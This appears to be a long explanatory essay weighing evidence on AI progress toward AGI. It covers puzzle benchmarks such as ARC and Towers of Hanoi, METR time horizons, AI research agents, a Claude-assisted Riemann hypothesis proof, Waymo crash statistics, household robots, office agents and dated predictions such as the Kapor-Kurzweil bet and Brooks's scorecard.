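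ARC Prize defines an AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra met that standard for one family of skills, if efficiency is measured by the number of moves. But the 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 to have a person attempt one. Outsiders also cannot tell how many similar games Astra was trained on, so the doubt about ARC-AGI-2 applies here too.

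### Why longer puzzles defeated thinking models

In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested thinking models on four puzzles. Each puzzle's rules stayed the same and only its length grew, and a program checked every move. In the Towers of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, from 31 with five disks to 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

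Ordinary models did as well as or better than thinking models on easy puzzles. Thinking models did better on larger ones, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. On the Towers of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. As they approached that point, the thinking models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm to carry out made no real difference. The Apple team suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

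The best-known reply, a comment titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. The model Claude Opus wrote most of it. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong on puzzles that can't be solved. The objection was correct, and the Apple team removed those cases from a revised version of its paper. The team added that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

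Lawsen's other main objection, that the models ran out of room for their answers, is weaker. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk one. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models were choosing to stop early. But the Apple team found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and saving space does not explain a wrong move. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution, and they nearly always got it right, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. The models could evidently write out the method as a program but could not reliably carry it out move by move.

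A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly on a graph even when its error rate per move stays constant. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of a perfect solution is 73 per cent with five disks, 28 per cent with seven, 8 per cent with eight and 0.6 per cent with nine, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. This calculation uses LeCun's formula for compounding error, which fits this task quite well. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a version of the puzzle with shuffled disk labels, so that models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate, which the paper treats as evidence against a failure of reasoning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also found abrupt failures on other puzzles,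 and concluded that reasoning had become unreliable but had not stopped.

Random slips do not fully explain these failures, however. In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves right with ten disks but made an error before the 50th move with twelve. If its error rate per move were constant, the first error should not have come earlier with more disks.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time so that output length would not be a problem, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth indefinitely. The River Crossing results changed greatly once every case had a solution. With a boat that held four, the model got 100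 pairs across. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of crossings work. It had little trouble with a boat that held two, although most of the models Apple tested had failed to get three pairs across with a boat that size.

The Apple team did not let the models use tools because they wanted to test the models' own reasoning. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, measured how much difference tools make. They had models reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time, where finding each term depended on knowing all the earlier ones. As the formula grew, both small and leading models became much worse at finding the next term, but this collapse did not happen when they could write and run code. The voting system described earlier, which solved the 20-disk puzzle in over a million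 moves, got round the problem in another way.

Apple's result is a sound finding about what some models could do unaided in 2025. It is a poor guide to what systems built from such models can do, because those systems can use tools, as people use pen and paper for long sums. AGI, if anyone builds it, will be a system of this kind.

A failed test would be good evidence of a permanent limit if newer models with better harnesses kept failing it and there were a reason to expect that to continue. Few of these failures have persisted in this way. We should also expect low scores on new tests because of how designers choose the problems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the aim of the series as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so each new version starts from whatever current models do badly. Each version also gives developers an obvious target. A low first score therefore shows where current models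 are weakest, but it is little evidence of how later models will perform.

### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons depend less on a single type of puzzle and place models from different years on one scale. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve for the probability of success against the time a person needs. The 50 per cent horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put this horizon at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that the horizon of the leading models had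 doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most work, so METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter. If a model's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, a model with even odds at two hours has odds of two to one at one hour and four to one, or 80 per cent, at 30 minutes. For 99 per cent reliability, the task could last only about 73 seconds. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It says that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown in a very similar way. If that holds at higher reliability, the gap only delays dependable automation.

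The 50 per cent figure also hides wide variation between tasks. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. In its tests on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were which could rely on the model for some two-hour jobs and avoid it for others.

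In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The longest tasks in its original collection took people about 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to half, so METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that to measure it. If the model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the estimate relies on extending the curve beyond the data, and small changes in a few results can move it by many hours. METR can then say that the horizon is long, but it can't confidently distinguish 20 hours from 40. Estimates of shorter horizons also shift when the method changes. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks, and in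 March it corrected a statistical mistake.

The tasks also differ from most jobs in that they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR compares the model with a new recruit or freelancer rather than someone who knows the project. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In other fields METR found similar exponential growth from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An eight-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't imply that a model can do a day's work as a solicitor or a site manager.

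### Research questions with no answer key

A program can check the results of the ARC games, the Towers of Hanoi and METR's tasks, and could check the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that a program cannot check. They used the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so that the agents could not look up the answers, and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the agents' work. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a budget of $3,000 for the model and further credits for experiments.

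The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues who gave a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the study of tables, the agent tried a handful of signals, found that none worked and concluded that no working signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

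The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to their own, but problems arose in the later work. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers rejected draft after draft, often for the same faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again, though both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's own Codex software, made many of the same mistakes on the question about tables, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

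This is the clearest reason not to infer general ability from high scores on checkable tasks. An agent can run experiments expertly and still be bad at choosing which ones are worth running. Anyone who expects AI research to automate itself because models excel at well-defined problems would have to explain why that skill did not carry over here.

The study covered only two questions, though, and the agents' failures should be interpreted as cautiously as those in Apple's study. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also say that several of the team's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they published the reviews so that others could check their reading. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them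 towards negative results. Both models came before Astra. Some progress in AI may need only steady improvement on well-defined measures, in which case agents could speed it up without being good at open-ended research.

This weakness may not last if AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because companies could then use their judgments to train agents by reinforcement learning, as they already do with problems in mathematics and code. The reviewing agents that Kirgis and colleagues set up never accepted a draft, which is encouraging, but every draft was poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The next test would need to include some papers that deserve to pass.

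## Cars, robots and office agents in use

On 22 November 2026, two days after Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude, Elon Musk wrote on X, "Undeniable superintelligence has arrived." El Cronista (2026) pointed out that he did not name a model or give specific evidence. Yann LeCun replied with his post about self-driving cars and robots that cannot match an eight-year-old. NDTV quotes a reader who had mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the Rs in "strawberry" and thought LeCun was now making the same mistake.

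Musk's example was a problem whose answer a computer can check, while LeCun's were jobs done in streets and kitchens. Both kinds of evidence are worth examining, as is AI's record in offices, which neither man mentioned.

### Where the proof stands

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. It states that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. Alpöge published his proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

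A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows, but not that it is the one mathematicians care about. A proof that relied on a slightly wrong definition of the zeta function would pass. The volunteers who examined Alpöge's work therefore took the wording of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics that specialists had already vetted, according to their joint statement of 21 November, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this wording exactly. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs.

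The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalised version, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calling that version "vastly more important". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the original, had not decided by December whether to pay, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules predate such uses of AI. They require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of acceptance by mathematicians before a committee meets, as eNCA (2026) explained when OpenAI claimed in September to have solved another of the institute's prize problems.

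The proof is almost certainly correct, but mathematicians still cannot say whether it contains new theory or combines known techniques on a scale no person had attempted. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, said, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," as quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

The proof is also weaker evidence of autonomy than Musk's post implies. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics he had not mastered. Mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, a person could have solved the problem unaided, though Claude would still have done something that almost no living mathematician could.

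Most people in this dispute use "superintelligence" to mean more than excelling in one field. Understanding AI suggests that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and code, so a model could settle the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. Lean can check each step of a model's proof immediately, but a car has no equivalent check on a manoeuvre before making it.

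### How far driverless cars have come

LeCun's "level 5" comes from a scale published by SAE International, a standards body for engineers.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does everything else |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when alerted |
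| 4 | Drives in certain conditions, and stops safely if it has to | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a competent person could | Nothing |

The levels describe where a car can drive and who is responsible, not how well it drives. A Level 4 car could be safer than any person within its own city, while a car that drives everywhere could be mediocre and still count as Level 5. LeCun was right that nobody has reached Level 5. The reader who told him that superhuman cars were already carrying passengers could also be right, because that reader was talking about Level 4.

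Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest Level 4 service in the United States. It operates in 15 American metropolitan areas, and its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area but only dozens in Denver. The service areas it lists, together with the expansion described in UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*, total roughly 5,000 square kilometres. That is about 0.05 per cent of the country's land, though Waymo provides a much larger share of the country's taxi rides.

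According to Waymo's published crash record, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 that average human drivers would have had.

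Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers deserves some suspicion because the company made it itself. Waymo raised the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32 per cent of such crashes that are never reported to police, according to a federal estimate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 per cent fewer injury crashes. The comparison leaves out motorways, where the cars have so far driven little, as El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) notes. The human average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so the comparison doesn't show whether the cars are safer than a careful driver.

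Outside researchers have reached a similar result with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the cars as safer "on a limited scale" and calls for a better federal monitoring system.

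The average combines very different results from different cities. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent above the human rate, but the sample was small. The remaining crashes are often another driver's mistake. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often.

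Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average drivers might have been involved in about three over the distance Waymo's cars have covered without a driver. A single crash with a full minibus could reverse the comparison.

Waymo's cars still rely on people for help in uncertain situations. The software sends a request to a remote worker, who can suggest a route round an obstacle but does not steer. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 such workers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, which is too few to drive them all by remote control. But the arrangement depends on the cars not all needing help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, requests for help piled up, and cars stood still at junctions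 until Waymo suspended the service. Human drivers would also have been delayed, but each could have worked out what to do without asking anyone.

### A teenager's 20 hours

LeCun compares a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice with the car companies' billions of hours of recordings. As one reader objected, this leaves out the 17 years before the practice. At 16 waking hours a day, the teenager has already spent about 100,000 hours, or 5,000 times as long as the driving practice, watching things move, judging distances and guessing what other people are about to do.

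LeCun could accept this objection, since he thinks children build a world model by watching and acting. The teenager learns quickly because she already knows that a child may follow a ball into the road, and only has to learn the pedals, the mirrors and the rules. The objection therefore makes his comparison unsurprising but does not refute his theory. A fairer test would compare her lessons with the extra training a driving system needs after learning from a large amount of general video.

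Self-driving cars also have to meet a higher standard than the teenager in LeCun's example. A teenager with twenty hours of practice may be allowed to drive but doesn't yet drive well. American teenagers have about three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, and many states require 40 or 50 hours of supervised practice before issuing a licence. No regulator would approve thousands of robot cars that drove like new 17-year-olds. Much of the extra data used to train self-driving cars goes into making them far safer than that.

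Most recorded driving is also uneventful, and a system learns almost nothing from another hour of empty road. Suppose a mattress slides off a lorry in a tunnel once in every 10 million miles of driving. Waymo's driverless cars would have met this about 27 times by June 2026. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year for 50 years has about a 6 per cent chance of meeting it, but we expect her to cope the first time. People do this by reasoning from what they know about mattresses and tunnels. It is hard to tell from crash rates how often driverless systems do the same, and how often they rely on having seen something similar.

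Other evidence also suggests that the systems generalise less well than people do. Someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can drive a hire car in Madrid on the day she arrives. But El Español reports that Waymo plans to carry its first passengers there in 2027, after employees have driven the cars manually to map the region and specialists have supervised tests. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' complaint that the cars' safety record comes only from city roads that Waymo had already mapped.

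LeCun is therefore right that machines learn to drive less efficiently than people, which by François Chollet's definition makes them less intelligent. This inefficiency matters less for what the cars can do, because a company has to train its system only once. Waymo can give each new car everything its fleet has learned, whereas each teenager has to learn from the beginning. Because the system can be copied, it may still replace many people who learn more efficiently.

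### Robots in the home

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do well in intelligence tests, but very hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. LeCun's remark about eight-year-olds is a version of the same observation, and none of the replies NDTV quotes disputed it.

Robots struggle with chores partly because there are few recordings for them to learn from. A car company can collect data by fitting cameras to cars that people already drive and recording how each driver uses the wheel and pedals. Almost nobody wears sensors while loading a dishwasher, and a human hand has more than 20 joints to track. Companies can pay people to guide robots through chores, but an hour of work yields only an hour of data. Simulations are cheaper, but they model wet sponges and crumpled sheets poorly.

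The robot maker 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot, Neo, in October 2025, and told buyers that an employee could guide the machine remotely through chores it had not learned. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried one that month found that a hidden operator controlled everything it did, and the robot took about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher. That was more than a year before LeCun's post, and robots have had time to improve. But no maker has published a record comparable to Waymo's, showing hours worked alone, tasks finished and things broken. Most of the evidence comes from the makers' own demonstrations, which show that a robot completed a task at least once but not how reliably it does so.

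An eight-year-old has had eight years of practice, so "no prior training" is as misleading here as it was for the teenager. But there is no Level 4 machine to counter LeCun's claim here, so his doubt is stronger.

### The cost of another nine

Andrej Karpathy, who led the team behind Tesla's driver-assistance software from 2017 to 2022, gave a general explanation of why an impressive demonstration can come years before a dependable product in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Engineers count reliability in nines. A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, 99 per cent is two and 99.9 per cent is three. Karpathy said that each nine takes about as much work as the one before. A demonstration that usually succeeds has reached only the first nine. He estimated that the team got through perhaps two or three in his five years at Tesla. He recalled a faultless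 ride in about 2014 in a driverless car from the company that became Waymo, a decade before such rides were common.

Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. An office task such as moving a firm's supplier records to a new system might have 100 steps, all of which must be right. By the formula for compounding error, an agent that is 99 per cent reliable per step will finish the whole task correctly 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. To succeed 99 per cent of the time, it needs about 99.99 per cent per step. By Karpathy's reckoning, raising the success rate from 90 to 99 per cent takes as much work as raising it from 37 to 90, though a customer watching a few trials might not notice the difference between 90 and 99. Mistakes are also harder to undo when an agent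 acts in the world than when a model only produces text.

The same scale gives a rough idea of how demanding driving is. Waymo estimates that human drivers have one injury crash in about 265,000 miles, which is between five and six nines per mile. Waymo's cars have one in about 1.5 million miles, roughly three-quarters of a nine better. A prototype that needed rescuing every 100 miles would look impressive on a short drive around Palo Alto but would have only two nines.

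Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is based on his experience, and a new method can make the next nine take less work than the last. Even if the work stays constant, the time can shrink because companies keep spending more. In METR's tests, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months. If longer tasks are simply made of more steps of the same kind, a task ten times as long requires one more nine of reliability per step. A tenfold increase takes a little over three doublings, so the trend amounts to one more nine about every two years, close to the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla. The agreement may be a coincidence, since METR's tasks have little in common with driving, but it suggests that slow gains in reliability and rapid growth in time horizon can be the same progress measured in two ways.

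How many nines a job needs depends on how much harm a mistake does and how easily someone can catch it. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. An agent drafts it correctly nine times in ten, and a person needs 10 minutes to check each draft and an hour to redo a bad one. The person then spends an average of 16 minutes per report, so even an agent with a single nine saves most of the hour. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 56, and the agent saves almost nothing. Nobody can check a car's decision at a junction this way. Karpathy argued that serious software is closer to driving than many people think, because one careless line can expose the private records of millions.

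In the same interview he put AGI about a decade away, which he said was pessimistic by San Francisco's standards but optimistic by most sceptics'. Even so, in January 2026 he wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to having agents write most of it.

### Agents at work

Agents are now common in offices, but even people who sell them have been disappointed. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Meta was spending well over $100 billion that year, largely on AI, so he had little reason to understate their progress. However, his remark reflects his high expectations as much as the agents' performance.

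The best-known experiment was in software, where agents are strongest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list 246 real tasks on large projects they knew well, then randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20 per cent. They had accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and reading, correcting and discarding suggestions takes time.

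That finding comes from early 2025, and it involved models that are now several generations old and programmers who could often fix a problem faster than they could explain it. When METR later tried to repeat the trial, the new estimates suggested that AI saved time, but METR thought them unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part and others held back tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the trial probably missed much of the benefit. Their reluctance is evidence that they found the tools useful, though the first trial showed how wrong programmers can be about whether AI helps them.

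Two studies from 2026 examined what happens after the code is written. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, by He and colleagues, compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that had not. The amount of code added rose three- to fivefold in the first month after adoption, but that gain disappeared within about two months. Warnings from automatic quality checks rose by about 30 per cent and code complexity by about 40 per cent, and both increases lasted. Complex code is harder to change, so some of the early speed probably came at the expense of speed in later months.

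Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar loss between writing code and getting software to users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to install it. The shortfall in downloads is not simply a failure of the agents, since people who already have similar apps may not want another.

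### Slow adoption or missing ability

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a much broader test in February 2025. He told Patel that companies announcing their own AGI milestones were "benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10 per cent a year. It now grows at about 3 per cent, which doubles output in a little over 23 years, whereas 10 per cent growth would double it in about seven. Nobody can pass this test by choosing a convenient definition or harness, but it measures habits, laws and investment as well as the machines, and the result would come late.

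The history of electricity shows how late the gains from a new technology can come. Power stations were selling current in the early 1880s, but American factories saw the largest gains only in the 1920s, so factory output in 1900 would have understated the electric motor's value. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The benefit came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

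Anyone who expects AGI soon can explain the modest results in offices in the same way, but the comparison has a weakness. Unlike a motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI that matched people across most mental tasks could read the company's manuals and ask its colleagues how things worked, much as a new employee does. The closer agents come to AGI, the less a firm should have to rearrange itself around them. If companies must still break work into small pieces, write elaborate instructions and check everything, that is partly because the agents lack some abilities.

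Waymo's territory is small because of both practical obstacles and the limits of its technology. The company has shown that its cars can drive safely on the streets it serves, but expanding takes permits, vehicles and money. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. It also has to map each new city first, because its cars are less adaptable than people. Household robots are limited mainly by their ability, since buyers willing to pay $20,000 have already removed most of the other obstacles.

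New firms are a better test of office agents than old ones. A company founded in 2026 has no old software, settled procedures or staff to retrain, so resistance to change can't explain much of how well agents do there. If agents could do whole jobs, firms of five people should be taking business from firms of 500 in accounting, insurance and law, as Waymo has begun to take passengers from taxi drivers. If the new firms also have to hire people to supervise the agents and repair their work, the agents are still not reliable enough to do whole jobs on their own.

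## Dated predictions and wagers

Satya Nadella's test, a world economy growing at 10 per cent a year, has no deadline, so nobody can fail it. Others in this dispute have named a year, and a few have bet money on their predictions.

Sceptics often begin with Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That had not happened by 1985. In the late 1950s, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. These failures justify some suspicion of new predictions that confidently name a date. But people repeat famous failures far more often than they quote cautious forecasts that turned out to be about right.

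*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a larger sample of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions varied widely, and the most common was 15 to 25 years ahead. If people say "about twenty years" in one decade and again in the next, the figure probably reflects what is comfortable to predict. It is near enough to be interesting, but far enough away that the speaker has usually retired before the prediction fails. Armstrong and Sotala also gave a reason to expect poor predictions. People learn to forecast well when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters do every day, but people who predict AGI get none for decades.

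Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts did no better than anyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their sample was also skewed towards people who chose to publish a date. In the 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980, and most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The database counts his survey as one prediction. So Simon was probably more optimistic than most of his colleagues, and the field has a better record than its best-known promises suggest.

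### Kapor against Kurzweil

The oldest open wager in this dispute is between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), they staked $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to his own foundation.

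Kapor argued that people have bodies and emotions and know a great deal that they have never put into words, so a machine without a human life could not keep passing as human. Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he reasoned that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that hardware and software able to emulate human intelligence would exist by the end of the 2020s.

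Developers built language models in a way that neither man described, by training them on text written by people with bodies. The models can therefore talk convincingly about toothache without having bodies themselves, and their developers did not need to reverse-engineer the brain. If Kurzweil wins, he will have been right about the date and the importance of computing power but wrong about the method. A win would therefore lend little support to his other forecasts that depend on brain scanning.

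*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the unusually strict rules the two men agreed on. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

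Most claims that a machine has passed a Turing test are based on much easier versions of the test. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges in five-minute chats by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd answers and flawed English. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil published a transcript to show how weak the chatbot was and did not claim the money. He predicted a long period of dubious claims. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported a much stronger result in 2025. Their judges chatted with a person and a language model at the same time for five minutes, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time.

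A judge can test far more in two hours. She can return to something the candidate said an hour earlier, teach it a card game, or insult it and check twenty minutes later whether it still seems offended. The machine must also hide what it does better than people, since translating a tax code into Finnish in three seconds would reveal that it is a machine. A system could therefore outperform people at most mental tasks and still fail the test, losing Kurzweil the bet. In September 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a pass an 85 per cent chance (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

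### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, the co-founder of iRobot who doubted in 2008 that AGI would arrive before 2030, has the most systematic record among the sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He gives a year before which something will not happen, a year by which it will, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. The table shows some of the results from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and his mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

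| Prediction of 2018 | Date | What happened | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas in late 2026 | Right, called early |
| A driverless taxi in one major city, with any pick-up and drop-off point | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Does not count, because people help remotely |
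| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Right, and too optimistic |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | No demonstration | Right |
| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one | Right, called early |
| A conversational agent with long-term context in general use | 2025 | Fluent chatbots without lasting memory | Too optimistic |
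| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 | Right |

Seventeen of Brooks's 18 predictions about cars are only that something will not happen before a given year or within his lifetime. Such predictions come true even if the thing never happens, so someone who had answered "not before 2100" every time would be doing about as well. Brooks's dates are valuable because other people were promising much earlier ones. He collected 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017 about self-driving cars, and none of the 18 that have come due has come true.

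Brooks's treatment of Waymo is less convincing. In January 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for developments that look like what he said would take longer but are not what everyone had been promised. He notes that Waymo's cars ask people for help and rarely drop him at his own door. Both complaints are fair, but a passenger in San Francisco can order a car with nobody in it, which is what most readers in 2018 would have taken his prediction to mean. Brooks also argues that remote helpers undermine the savings from removing the driver. Waymo's own figures work out to only one helper on duty for every 43 cars, although the company also pays people to clean the cars and shut doors that passengers leave open.

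Brooks reads his prediction about the next big thing more generously. He had said that something beyond deep learning would arrive after 2022 and that someone would already have published the key paper. ChatGPT took off in 2023, and the paper that introduced the design behind it appeared in 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. In January 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. But language models are deep learning, and Brooks himself describes them as networks of the same kind with many more layers. If "driverless" has to keep its 2018 meaning, "beyond deep learning" should too, and in that sense the prediction has not yet come true.

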